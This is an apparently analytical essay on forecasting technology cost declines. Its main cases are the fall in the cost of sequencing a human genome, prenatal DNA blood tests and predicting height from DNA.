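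Some of the same researchers have since applied this kind of testing to adoption. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast that solar power will supply about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy people consume today. Their 90% range runs from 18,000 to 290,000, a factor of 16.

### From an error in cost to an error in date

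Anyone waiting for a threshold wants to know the year in which the price will reach it. Let L be the natural logarithm of the factor by which the price still has to fall. The expected wait is L/k years. By then, independent shocks will have pushed the logarithm of the price off course by a typical amount of σ√(L/k). The trend covers k each year, so dividing by k turns that error into years. The crossing date therefore has

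mean L/k and variance Lσ²/k³.

For a continuous random walk, these are also the exact mean and variance of the time at which the price first touches the threshold.

If a technology's price must fall to a quarter of its current level, L = ln 4 = 1.386. With Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules, k = 0.10 and σ = 0.15, the expected wait is 13.9 years, with a standard deviation of 5.6 years. The price has about a one in ten chance of falling that far within 8 years, and about a one in ten chance of taking more than 21.

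The table applies the same calculation to several technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's rounded estimates.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost, k | Yearly noise, σ | Expected years to a fourfold fall | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Acrylic fibre | 0.10 | 0.06 | 14 | 2.2 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 14 | 5.6 |
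| Geothermal electricity | 0.05 | 0.02 | 28 | 2.1 |
| Magnesium | 0.04 | 0.09 | 35 | 13 |

Acrylic fibre and solar modules have the same expected date, but the date for solar is two and a half times as uncertain. Dates for slow trends can be very uncertain because k is cubed in the formula, though some slow trends, such as geothermal electricity, are steady enough to offset this. Across all 53 technologies, costs that fell faster also tended to be noisier, so a rapid fall doesn't guarantee a precise date.

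These standard deviations are too small because the formula treats k as known and the shocks as independent. With 33 past yearly changes, the estimate of k for solar modules has a standard error of 0.026. The expected wait is 19 years if the true value is one standard error lower and 11 years if it is one standard error higher. With only five past changes, the same calculation gives a range of 8 to 42 years. Runs of good and bad years also increase the uncertainty. With Farmer and Lafond's correlation of 0.63, the standard deviation rises from 5.6 to 7.7 years, and including the uncertainty in k brings it to roughly nine.

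The estimated threshold may also be wrong. A factor-of-two error in it moved the predicted date by two years in the last section's example. At this slower pace, the same error moves the date by seven years, about as much as all the correlated shocks together. A forecaster might therefore gain as much from asking buyers what they would pay as from studying another decade of prices.

The uncertainty in the date of a switch can also exceed the time the switch takes. At k = 0.10, buyers whose thresholds have a spread of 0.2 would go from 10% to 90% adoption in about five years. Fourteen years ahead, a forecaster could predict with some confidence that the switch would be quick without knowing which decade it would happen in.

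### How often progress jumps

These extrapolations assume that costs move in ordinary yearly steps, but a sudden jump could bring the crossing of a threshold forward by decades. The largest collection of such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project behind Katja Grace's article on discontinuities. The researchers looked for technologies that might have improved abruptly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, and then chose measures for which they could find historical data.

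The researchers measured jumps in years, as Grace's article does. They took the time the progress would have needed at the earlier rate and subtracted the time it actually took. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

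The project covered 37 trends according to Grace's article and 38 according to the page AI Impacts last updated in March 2021. The page lists 88 jumps, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump, and 12 had one that was both large and robust.

Those proportions can't serve as a general rate, because the researchers picked cases that looked sudden. AI Impacts calls the figures a loose upper bound for similar trends, but adds that it may have missed jumps in trends it studied only for limited periods. The cost studies have the opposite bias, because they draw on published experience curves, and Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies whose costs had clearly fallen.

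Few of the 88 jumps were in cost. Seventy-three were in features of products, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, which engineers can increase abruptly if someone is willing to pay. The atomic bomb put explosive energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of trend, but there was no clear jump in energy per dollar. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the researchers doubt that it caused a large jump in cost relative to the value of the cotton.

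Nuño Sempere, whose list of 50 technologies came up in the 2021 conversation on gradualism, wanted to estimate how often technologies jump without selecting cases that looked sudden. Sempere took the technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged each mostly from its Wikipedia article. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the list, and guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps. Sempere therefore estimated a prior of roughly 10% that a technology ever has such a jump, and about 1% a year for those that do, or 0.1% a year overall. For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to about 30% and 2% a year but admitted having no principled basis for the adjustment.

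The weak point is one person's quick judgement of what counts as a big jump. AI Impacts had already examined eight of the 50 technologies in detail. Sempere had marked seven of those eight as plausibly having had a big jump, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three. Sempere's guess of one third is in line with that, though eight cases are very few.

At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large, robust jump during the 14-year wait in the solar example is a little over 1%, so ordinary shocks add far more uncertainty. Breaks in trend may matter more than jumps. If the yearly fall in log cost doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 halfway through the wait, the price would reach its threshold three and a half years early, but no single year's price would be far enough ahead of the old trend to count as a jump. AI Impacts noticed several such breaks in other measures. Book production in western Europe had been doubling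 every 104 years, but began doubling every 43 years soon after the invention of the printing press. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

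## The price of sequencing a human genome

The cost of DNA sequencing broke from its earlier trend in 2008. A human genome contains about three billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and sequencing means reading them in order. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency, tracked the cost of sequencing a genome at the laboratories it funds. That cost fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, when the published series ends. A straight line between these two points on a logarithmic chart falls by 44% a year. In October 2011, the actual cost was only a thirty-third of the value on that line.

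| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% a year |
| Oct 2007 to Oct 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% a year |
| Oct 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% a year |
| April 2015 to Oct 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 70% in six months |
| Oct 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 12% a year |

NHGRI's chart compares these costs with the 29% yearly fall of Moore's law. Sequencing costs fell faster than that until 2011, and again for a few months in 2015, but have fallen much more slowly since then, although people usually show the chart as proof that sequencing beats Moore's law.

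### What the figures include

NHGRI's laboratories reported what they spent on reading a million bases of DNA from any organism, and the institute calculated what a human-sized genome would cost at that rate, rather than averaging the costs of real human genomes. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) explains that the laboratories worked on chimpanzees, chickens, honeybees and sea urchins for much of the 2000s. Human projects did not make up most of their output until 2009.

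The calculation is

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage,

where coverage is the number of times the machines read each base on average. Machines read DNA in short, overlapping pieces and make mistakes, so a laboratory has to read everything several times. The shorter the pieces, the more coverage it needs to put them in order.

The figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, the price of each machine spread evenly over three years, and the computing needed to produce the raw data. They leave out quality control, the development of new methods, and all later analysis, such as finding where a person's DNA differs from the standard human sequence and working out what the differences mean.

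Real projects could cost much more than the curve suggests. The dog genome, which is about as large as a human one, had cost around $30 million by the time it came out in 2005. The curve gives $13.8 million for October of that year, but the project had paid the higher prices of earlier years. The often-quoted $2.7 billion for the Human Genome Project, which produced the first human sequence, overstates the cost of sequencing because it includes mapping, new technology and the genomes of several other species. The working draft of the human sequence cost about $300 million.

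### From $7 million to $10,000

In October 2007, a forecaster who extended the trend of the previous six years would have expected the $10,000 genome in early 2023, more than 15 years away, but sequencing reached that price in four years.

Farmer and Lafond's error formula would not have given enough warning, because nothing like the coming change had happened in the six years up to 2007. The six yearly changes in log cost had a standard deviation of about 0.18. From these changes, the formula predicts a cost of about $1.3 million in October 2011, with a 90% range from roughly $500,000 to $3.3 million. The actual cost was less than 1/160 of the central forecast.

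A new kind of machine caused the drop. Until October 2007, all the figures came from Sanger sequencing, a 1970s method that reads pieces of 500 to 600 bases. From January 2008 they came from "second-generation" machines. The type that soon became dominant reads pieces of only 75 to 150 bases, but reads enormous numbers of them at once. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of reading a million bases fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost of a genome fell only by a factor of five, because NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from 6 to 30 to make up for the shorter pieces.

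The new machines also depended on data from the old ones. Short pieces of DNA are hard to assemble from scratch, but a computer can match them to an existing human sequence, and the Human Genome Project had spent years producing one with Sanger machines.

A forecaster would have had more warning from following the sequencing machines than from following the costs. In *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025), the head of Illumina, the largest maker of these machines, dates their second generation to 2005 and says a genome cost around $1 million on an early model. NHGRI often collected data on new machines before its laboratories used them for routine work, but it left the second-generation machines out of the cost curve until 2008. A well-informed forecaster in 2007 could therefore have expected a sevenfold fall, to around $1 million, once the laboratories switched.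 The further fall to under $8,000 came from improvements to the new machines, and their short record gave little basis for predicting it.

Wright's law seems to fit the data much better. Each time the laboratories' total output since 2001 doubled, the cost of a genome fell by 40% up to 2007, by 50% from 2007 to 2011, and by 40% from 2011 to 2022. But between 2007 and 2011, NHGRI's sequencing budget fell from about $124 million a year to $110 million, while total output grew about 870-fold. The laboratories read more DNA because reading it had become cheaper. To use Wright's law in 2007, a forecaster would have needed to predict that output, and therefore to predict the fall in cost first.

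### From $10,000 to $100

By October 2011, the easiest mistake to make was expecting the new pace to last. At the average rate of the previous four years, sequencing a genome would have cost $1,000 around the end of 2012 and $100 in the spring of 2014. Some companies were even more ambitious. Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) mentions one start-up that promised a $100 genome and another that had bet on $30.

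The cost of sequencing a human genome barely fell between April 2012, when it was $5,901, and October 2014, when it was $5,731. During 2012 it rose by 12%. It first dropped below $1,000 in February 2019, about six years later than expected.

The four-year average covers uneven annual drops in cost of 95%, 79%, 59% and 73%. The first drop, which came when the laboratories changed machines, accounts for 44% of the total fall on a logarithmic scale, and they could make that change only once. The average for the whole decade from 2001 would have given a somewhat better forecast, with the $100 genome in mid-2016, but this was also much too early.

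Rob Carlson of Biodesic, whose charts of the cost of reading and writing DNA became known as Carlson curves, blamed a lack of competition. In *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014), he argued that Illumina made so much of the world's sequencing equipment that it in effect set prices for the whole industry. Better machines lowered Illumina's costs, but it had little reason to pass the savings on. Carlson therefore changed the chart's label from "cost" to "price". The difference had hardly mattered while costs sometimes fell tenfold in a year.

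The next big fall only partly fits this explanation. In 2015 the cost dropped by 70% in six months, after Illumina, which still dominated the market, released the HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that used much the same chemistry on a larger scale. However, prices have fallen again since rivals arrived. Ultima Genomics (2022) announced a $100 genome in May 2022, eight years after the extrapolated date, and Ultima had it on sale by February 2024.

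### What a $100 genome costs

By 2026 several makers were advertising genomes for $200 or less, but their prices cover different things.

| Machine or method | Advertised price per genome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ultima UG200 | $60 | List price, calculated over four wafers (the discs that hold the DNA) |
| Element VITARI | $100 | $1 per billion bases; the machine costs $689,000 |
| Roche Axelios 1 | $150 | A run of 16 genomes on a sensor that the laboratory uses 20 times |
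| Illumina NovaSeq X | $200 | Sequencing supplies only, with the largest flow cell (the slide that holds the DNA) |
| Illumina TruPath | $395 | All supplies and analysis |

The Ultima price comes from the company's page on *whole genome sequencing*. The Element price comes from the Element Biosciences (2026) announcement of a machine due to ship in the second half of 2026. According to *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026), a post on the genomics blog Omics! Omics!, Roche had not said what the reusable sensor would cost. Illumina (2026) charges more for TruPath partly because it covers regions of the genome that sequencing in short pieces usually misses.

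Illumina's $200 figure also depends on an assumption of 100 billion bases per genome, given in a footnote to *Broader, deeper sequencing with the NovaSeq X Series*. Elsewhere on the same page, Illumina assumes more than 120 billion to reach a coverage of 30. At that amount, the supplies would cost at least $240.

The machine can cost more per genome than the supplies. Element's machine reads about 30 genomes in 36 hours, or around 7,300 a year if it never stops. At that rate, spreading its price over three years, as NHGRI does, would add about $31 to the cost of each genome. A laboratory that reads only 1,000 genomes a year would add $230.

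None of the cheapest offers is therefore comparable with NHGRI's $525, which includes staff, machines and overheads. By NHGRI's definition, the $100 genome may not exist yet. There was a similar gap in 2010, when the "$10,000 genome" covered only flow cells and chemicals, and NHGRI's figure was around $30,000.

### Which projects each price made possible

*Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (2026), by Adam Felsenfeld and Kris Wetterstrand of NHGRI, matches the cost curve to the research of the time. It describes a series of projects that became practical as costs fell. Most of them started before their researchers could afford to sequence full genomes.

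| Project | Cost of a full genome at the time | What researchers did instead |
|---|---|---|
| HapMap, 2002–2005 | $70 million to $14 million | Sequenced selected regions, then tested more people for the variants they found |
| 1000 Genomes, from 2008 | $250,000 to $500,000 | Read whole genomes at low coverage, and genes at higher coverage |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, about 2007–2014 | $7 million to $5,000 | Sequenced chosen genes, then all genes |
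| Single-gene diseases, from 2010 | $47,000 to $29,000 | Sequenced the genes of a few patients and relatives |
| Common diseases, from about 2015 | About $1,000 | Used a mix of full genomes and genes only |

HapMap was an international survey of the DNA differences between people. It sampled more than 250 people, and sequencing their full genomes might have cost over $2.5 billion. The researchers sequenced only parts of the genome and discovered that people inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks. A laboratory can therefore test one variant and infer others nearby. Companies used this pattern to make chips that test for known variants without sequencing. A chip now tests nearly two million variants for about $50, and by 2019 such chips had helped researchers link more than 70,000 variants to diseases and other traits.

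The 1000 Genomes Project was a larger survey, and its approval looks much like a buyer reaching a threshold price. NHGRI discussed a version of it for more than a year. Some advisers thought the information wasn't worth the money, and others objected that the samples came without medical records. The project began in 2008, while the cost of a genome was falling from $3.1 million in January to $340,000 in October. Full coverage was still too expensive, so the researchers used cheaper methods rather than wait. In 2019, 11 years later, they sequenced 2,000 of the samples again with full coverage for about $3 million in total.

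The Cancer Genome Atlas compared tumours with healthy tissue from the same patients, so it needed two sequences per person, and it studied up to hundreds of people with each type of cancer. The researchers began with selected genes and moved on to the exome, the few percent of the genome that codes for proteins, which then cost at most a fifth as much to sequence as a full genome. The project helped identify nearly 300 genes that drive cancer.

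Finding the cause of a single-gene disease requires studying far fewer people, because nearly all patients carry the faulty variant and almost none of their healthy relatives do. The variant also usually lies in the exome. In 2010 researchers first showed that they could find such a cause by comparing a handful of exomes.

Common diseases such as diabetes are much harder to study. Dozens or hundreds of variants, most of them outside the exome, each have a small effect, so researchers need whole genomes from very many people. Two American programmes together aim to sequence 300,000 genomes and 250,000 exomes. At $1,000 each, the genomes alone would cost $300 million.

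Some patients justified a much higher price than any in these surveys. Slides by Davies describe a boy with a severe bowel disease who had been through more than 100 operations that cost over $1 million. Sequencing his exome cost about $75,000, which was small compared with the cost of continuing without a diagnosis. It revealed a fault in a single gene, and his doctors gave him a bone marrow transplant.

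The cost of sequencing fell by a factor of more than 900 in four years, but new uses kept appearing over nearly two decades, because the people who wanted sequencing had widely different price thresholds.

### How workarounds soften a threshold

An exome has usually cost between a third and a seventh as much to sequence as a full genome. A project that can manage with exomes can therefore start earlier, and how much earlier depends on how fast the cost is falling. If an exome costs a third as much, the project can start 2.6 years earlier at the 2001–2007 rate of decline. At the 2007–2011 rate, it can start only eight months earlier, so waiting for full genomes may be almost as good. At the rate of the plateau that followed, it can start more than six years earlier.

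Researchers could also choose how much sequencing to do. Early mammal projects often read each base only about twice, which was enough for some comparisons between species, and added more coverage when costs fell. A fruit fly's genome is about a twentieth the size of most vertebrates', so scientists could compare two species of fly before they could afford to compare larger animals. Prenatal blood tests also need much less sequencing than a full genome. Because so many partial versions were available, there was no single price at which researchers went from having no genetic data to having all of it.

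These workarounds have limits. Exome sequencing misses most of the variants behind common diseases, and chips find only the variants their makers already know about. Cheaper sequencing even set back research on large rearrangements of DNA. Sanger machines could detect these by 2004, though at a prohibitive cost, but their cheaper replacements read DNA in short pieces and often missed them. Anyone who needs a high-quality genome built from much longer pieces has to track a separate price, which is about $20,000, down from around $1 million five years earlier.

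A workaround such as sequencing only part of a genome can also become more expensive than sequencing all of it. The laboratory first has to separate that part from the rest, and cheaper sequencing doesn't by itself make this step cheaper. In an announcement by Ultima Genomics (2025), Kenny Beckman of the University of Minnesota, an Ultima customer, reported that sequencing the whole genome had become cheaper than isolating and sequencing a thousandth of it. This comparison may not hold everywhere. *Element Previews High-Throughput VITARI* (Omics! Omics!, 2026) reports that Element expects to offer exomes for about $10, a tenth of its price for a whole genome, with a method that isolates the genes inside the sequencing machine.

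### Labour, analysis and interpretation

In *"Learning Curves" and Genomics* in 2008, Carlson considered what would happen when one person could sequence one genome a day. A technician cost about $300 a day including benefits, which would be 30% of the price of a $1,000 genome. Carlson calculated that after a profit margin, only about $500 would remain for chemicals, the machine and everything else. Carlson also expected a shortage of machines. Sequencing 1% of Americans in a year would take more than 2,700 machines running day and night, so prices would probably stay high and sequencing would remain "a tool of the wealthy" for many years.

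Neither limit lasted, because machines came to sequence far more than one genome per person per day. According to Ultima Genomics (2026), its largest machine can read more than 60,000 genomes a year, or about 164 a day. If one technician looks after one machine, Carlson's $300 comes to less than $2 per genome. Fifty such machines could sequence 1% of Americans in a year. Carlson correctly identified a cost that didn't fall with the price of chemicals, but assumed it would stay the same for each genome.

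Hospitals have costs that are harder to spread over many genomes. They have to collect samples, prepare the DNA, search it for harmful variants and explain the results to patients. They also need more accurate data than most research does. For cancer, they can require each base to be read more than 90 times on average, about three times the usual number.

*Continuing the sequence?*, a Scottish study of rare diseases, estimated that sequencing a patient and both parents cost £6,625, including £3,060 for the sequencing itself and £1,684 for data analysis. If the sequencing itself had been free, the total would still have been £3,565. *Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine* found that profiling a tumour sample in Norway cost $2,944. Staff accounted for 35% of that, and free supplies would have lowered the total by only 34%.

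Sequencing can cost more than interpretation, though. *The complete costs of genome sequencing* examined a British hospital laboratory that handled 399 samples a year and spent £7,050 on each rare-disease case of three samples. Around 70% of its costs were for supplies used during sequencing. Such a laboratory could save a great deal if sequencing became cheaper, but it may be too small to get the lowest advertised prices, which often require large batches.

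Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute the spread of sequencing in clinics partly to lower costs and partly to large studies that had linked variants to diseases. A clinic that paid to sequence a patient's genome in 2005 would have found many variants that nobody could explain. The same data became easier to interpret as more people's genomes were sequenced, so a genome became more useful while its cost fell. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect the next obstacle to be combining millions of patients' records, which depends on compatible data systems and patient consent.

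## Prenatal blood tests and predicting height from DNA

Cheaper DNA reading made it possible to screen a pregnancy for Down syndrome with a blood test and to predict someone's height from DNA. The blood test needs far less interpretation than sequencing a patient's genome, because the laboratory only has to count pieces of DNA, not work out what the variants mean. Predicting height is harder, since thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. Most women at high risk in the Netherlands switched to the blood test within months, while height prediction took more than a decade to approach its limit.

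### Counting DNA in a mother's blood

Down syndrome results from an extra copy of chromosome 21. To confirm it before birth, doctors need cells from the pregnancy, which they usually get by amniocentesis, drawing fluid from the womb with a needle. Around 2010 they commonly quoted a miscarriage risk of 0.5% to 1%, though later studies put the added risk at 0.3% or less. Clinics therefore began with a safer test that combined an ultrasound scan with protein measurements from the mother's blood. They offered amniocentesis to the few per cent of women whose result suggested a high chance of Down syndrome.

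In 1997 Dennis Lo and colleagues discovered fragments of fetal DNA in pregnant women's blood. Typically about 10% of the loose DNA in the blood comes from the fetus and the rest from the mother. Chromosome 21 supplies roughly 1.3% of all the fragments. If the fetus has three copies of that chromosome instead of two, it contributes 50% more chromosome 21 fragments, but the total from mother and fetus rises by only 5%.

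Detecting such a small rise requires counting many fragments. If a laboratory expects n fragments from chromosome 21, chance alone typically moves the count by about √n. Suppose the laboratory wants the extra fragments to number six times that, so that a cut-off halfway between healthy and affected pregnancies rarely misclassifies either. Then 0.05n = 6√n, so n = 14,400, and the laboratory has to read about 1.1 million fragments in all. If only 4% of the DNA is fetal, it has to read 6.9 million.

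This task suited second-generation sequencing machines well because short pieces are enough for counting. At NHGRI's October 2007 costs, reading five million fragments one at a time by the older Sanger method would have cost over $1 million. Six months later, reading five million 25-base pieces on the new machines cost about $1,900. By October 2011 it cost about $11, though preparing each woman's sample separately added to that.

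The first demonstrations came in 2008. Stephen Quake's group at Stanford read about five million fragments per sample from 18 pregnancies and identified all 12 with an extra chromosome, including nine with Down syndrome. Lo's group in Hong Kong then correctly classified 28 pregnancies, half of them affected.

The Californian company Sequenom began selling a prenatal blood test for Down syndrome in October 2011, three years after sequencing had become cheap enough to make one possible. It had planned to launch a test based on a different method in 2009, but cancelled the launch after finding that employees had mishandled the data. Doctors also needed evidence from larger trials. A trial published in the same month as the 2011 launch covered about 1,700 pregnancies. The test detected 98.6% of those with Down syndrome and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others.

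### How quickly women switched

Dutch law required a government licence for the test, and laboratories received one in April 2014 to offer it to women at raised risk. Over the next five months, 1,413 women got a high-risk result from the older screening, and 1,211 of them (86%) chose the blood test. The programme's researchers estimated that amniocentesis and similar invasive tests fell by 62%. They followed 1,376 of the women who had the blood test, and only 38 had a pregnancy with one of the three chromosome disorders it covered. The test detected 37 of these and gave five false positives, so nearly all the women with unaffected pregnancies could avoid an invasive procedure.

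In the threshold model, these women had similar thresholds. They all wanted the same information, and the only other way to get it was expensive and put the pregnancy at risk. Their clinics already took blood samples and explained screening results, so a woman had little else to arrange or pay for. The price of the test was probably low enough for most of them well before the licence arrived. Demand rose all at once because the licence removed a bottleneck, not because the price fell below their thresholds during those five months.

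Uptake was lower in the next group. From April 2017, Dutch clinics offered the test to every pregnant woman for €175. In the first year 73,239 women took it, or 42% of those pregnant, while 4% chose the older screening and 54% had neither. For a woman at ordinary risk, the choice was between a safe, cheap test and no test. Many women don't want the information at any price, so uptake in this group may never reach 86%. The government set the date of both waves, so a forecaster could not have predicted either date from a chart of sequencing costs.

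### Why early searches found few variants for height

Laboratories can reuse the mother's DNA in these blood samples. *Genotype imputation from low-coverage data for medical and population genetic analyses* describes a test on 1,911 prenatal samples. Researchers inferred the variants that the light sequencing had missed and used them to predict height. The predictions explained 24% of the variation in height. The researchers also needed estimates of each variant's effect, which come from studies of far more people.

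Such a study, called a genome-wide association study, uses chips to record hundreds of thousands of variants in each person and tests each variant separately for a link with height. Since this amounts to about a million independent tests, many variants would appear linked to height by chance. Researchers therefore accept a link only if chance would produce one that strong fewer than five times in 100 million tests.

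The first three studies of height covered more than 50,000 people and found only 54 regions of the genome, which explained about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a 2010 study of over 180,000 people raised the count to 180 regions, but these still explained only about 10%. Twin studies attribute about 80% of the variation in height to inherited differences, and geneticists called the gap between the two figures "missing heritability".

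The simplest explanation was that most effects were too small for these studies to detect. A variant that explains a fraction q of the variation has an even chance of passing the test when the sample reaches about 30/q people, or 30,000 people for a variant that explains 0.1%. If 10,000 equally important variants together explain half the variation in height, each explains 0.005%, and a study needs about 600,000 people to have an even chance of detecting any given one.

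Chips made studies of that size affordable well before full sequencing was cheap enough. In July 2017 UK Biobank, a British health research project, released chip data on 488,377 volunteers. At $50 each, the chips would cost $24 million, whereas full genomes at that summer's prices would have cost more than $500 million. Chips had already dropped below $50 by 2014 and their price has hardly changed since, but samples kept growing as researchers recruited more volunteers and pooled their data. The largest height study, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), covered 5.4 million people, about 2.5 million of them customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe.

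Yengo and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data to show how discoveries had grown with sample size among people of European ancestry.

| People studied | Variants that passed the test | Share of the genome near them |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |

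The number of variants found grew steadily because their effects vary so widely in size. If there had been 10,000 variants with equal effects, a study of about 350,000 people would have found 10% of them, and a study of about 900,000 would have found 90%. Differences in effect size spread out discovery, just as differences between buyers spread out adoption.

### A smooth formula for accuracy

A predictor doesn't have to identify variants with certainty. It can add up thousands of rough estimates, as long as they are right on average. Hans Daetwyler and colleagues published a formula in 2008 for how accurate this should be:

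R² = h² × N h² ÷ (N h² + M).

R² is the share of variation in the trait that the predictor explains, N is the number of people in the study, and h² is the heritability that the measured variants can capture, which is about 0.5 for height. M is the effective number of variants, which is much smaller than the number on a chip because people inherit neighbouring variants together.

If the heritability is spread evenly, the true effects (the signal) have a variance of h²/M, and the error in each estimate (the noise) has a variance of about 1/N. The signal's share of the total is (h²/M) ÷ (h²/M + 1/N), which simplifies to N h² ÷ (N h² + M). Multiplying this by h² gives the share of all variation in the trait that the prediction explains.

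For people of European ancestry, geneticists often take M to be around 60,000. A study of 10,000 people then gives R² = 0.5 × 5,000 ÷ 65,000, or 3.8%. With 100,000 people, R² is 0.5 × 50,000 ÷ 110,000, or 23%, and with a million it is 0.5 × 500,000 ÷ 560,000, or 45%. Most of the improvement comes in the middle of the range, and R² can't exceed 50% however large the sample.

The curve has no threshold. Going from 10% to 90% of the maximum accuracy takes 81 times as many people, from about 13,000 to 1.1 million. Between 2010 and 2022, the largest height samples in the table doubled every 2.4 years. At that pace, that increase would take about 15 years.

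### The forecast of a sharp threshold

Vattikuti, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Applying compressed sensing to genome-wide association studies*, a paper that a journal published in 2014, had reason to expect something more abrupt. They borrowed a theory from signal processing about how to solve problems with more unknowns than measurements. With 700,000 variants and 12,000 people, infinitely many combinations of effects fit the data equally well. If only a few variants matter, though, a method called the lasso can often find them. It chooses the effects x that minimise

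‖y − Ax‖² + λ Σ|xⱼ|,

where y is the list of heights, A is the table of genotypes and λ sets the penalty for large effects. The penalty pushes most effects to exactly zero.

According to the theory, the sample needed is proportional to s, the number of variants that affect the trait, and depends only weakly on how many variants the chip tests. The lasso mostly picks the wrong variants until the sample reaches that size, then picks the right ones. Vattikuti and colleagues tested this with real genotypes and simulated traits. In one simulation, 125 variants out of about 8,000 determined the trait. When genes explained all the variation in the trait, the error in the estimated effects fell sharply at about 1,000 people, and the lasso had selected the right variants by about 1,500. When genes explained half the variation, as with height, selection needed about 5,000 people, and the error fell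 gradually. Their rule of thumb for such traits was a sample of about 30 times s.

They also found that changing the distribution of effect sizes hardly moved the threshold. This would be very different from ordinary association studies, where large effects appear long before small ones. Researchers could recognise the threshold without knowing s, because the typical statistical evidence for the selected variants got worse as the sample grew and then improved sharply. In real height data from 12,454 people it never improved sharply, which suggested that at least 400 variants affect height. A sharp improvement shows that a study has crossed the threshold, but unlike the neutron counts in Fermi's pile, it doesn't show how far away the threshold is.

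The physicist Stephen Hsu, one of the paper's senior researchers, was bolder in a solo paper, *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He suggested that researchers could find the variants behind a trait "all at once" after passing a critical sample size. He put that size at 300,000 people for a trait with 10,000 variants, and elsewhere in the paper at about a million for height. He expected to have enough data on height within five years, and thought a predictor might explain 60% or 70% of the variation.

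The figure of 10,000 variants was unreliable. Hsu had compared pairs of people and estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in height went with about 40 extra genetic differences. But the number of differences typically varies by about 1,500 between pairs for other reasons, and averaging still left noise of 50 to 100, more than the estimated effect of 40. A threshold forecast based on this estimate could easily have been several times too high or too low.

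### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank's 2017 release provided the data for a test. Lello, Avery and colleagues, with Hsu again a senior researcher, trained a lasso predictor on 453,000 people (*Accurate Genomic Prediction Of Human Height*, 2017; published in *Genetics* in 2018). In people left out of the training, predicted and actual height correlated at 0.64, so the predictor explained 41% of the variation. The correlation was 0.54 in a separate American sample genotyped on a different chip.

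Lello and colleagues report that most people were within about 3 centimetres of their predicted height, which seems optimistic. Height among adults of one sex has a standard deviation of nearly 7 centimetres, so a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual height leaves a typical error of about 5 centimetres, and just under half of people should fall within 3.

Hsu got the date and the rough sample size right, though only three years in advance. The forecast was impressive because the best-known variants then explained so little of the variation in height. The predictor also came close to the limit for the variants on the chip, although that limit was lower than Hsu had suggested.

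The evidence for a threshold is much weaker. Lello and colleagues show an abrupt change when they vary the penalty λ in a sample of fixed size, but when they vary the number of people from 100,000 upwards, accuracy rises smoothly and levels off. The smooth formula gives 40% for 453,000 people, almost exactly what they found. It gives 23% for 100,000, and earlier studies of about that size had reached 25%. The fit depends on M, since the formula would give 44% and 31% with M at 30,000, but both results can be explained without a threshold.

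Their predictor also used about 20,000 variants. If all of these really affected height, the rule of thumb would require 600,000 people, yet the predictor reached four fifths of the maximum with fewer people than that. This doesn't refute the rule, because many of the 20,000 may only be correlated with neighbouring variants that do affect height. The original paper is also consistent with the smooth result. Vattikuti and colleagues expected a sharp change in which variants the lasso selects but only gradual improvement in the estimated effects, and an accurate predictor needs both the right variants and good estimates of their effects.

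A later study from Hsu's group, *Biobank-scale methods and projections for sparse polygenic prediction from machine learning* (Raben, Lello and colleagues, 2023), found some signs of the predicted change in selection. When the group trained asthma predictors on larger and larger samples, the lasso at first added many variants with hardly any gain in accuracy. It then dropped most of them, and accuracy rose as it began adding variants again. The group describes its results across 11 traits as consistent with the rule of 30 but too uncertain to confirm it. The number of variants selected also tended to grow with the sample, roughly as N to the power 0.7, which makes s hard to estimate in advance. Without s, the theory can't be used to predict when the threshold will come.

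### Accuracy since 2018

Ten times as much data has improved height prediction only slightly. Yengo and colleagues' best predictor explains about 45% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, close to the 48% that Raben and colleagues project as the limit for their method. Earlier researchers who forecast smooth progress were also somewhat optimistic. They predicted that 6,000 to 7,000 variants would account for over 90% of the heritability that common variants can explain, but Yengo and colleagues needed around 10,000 to reach 80% to 90%.

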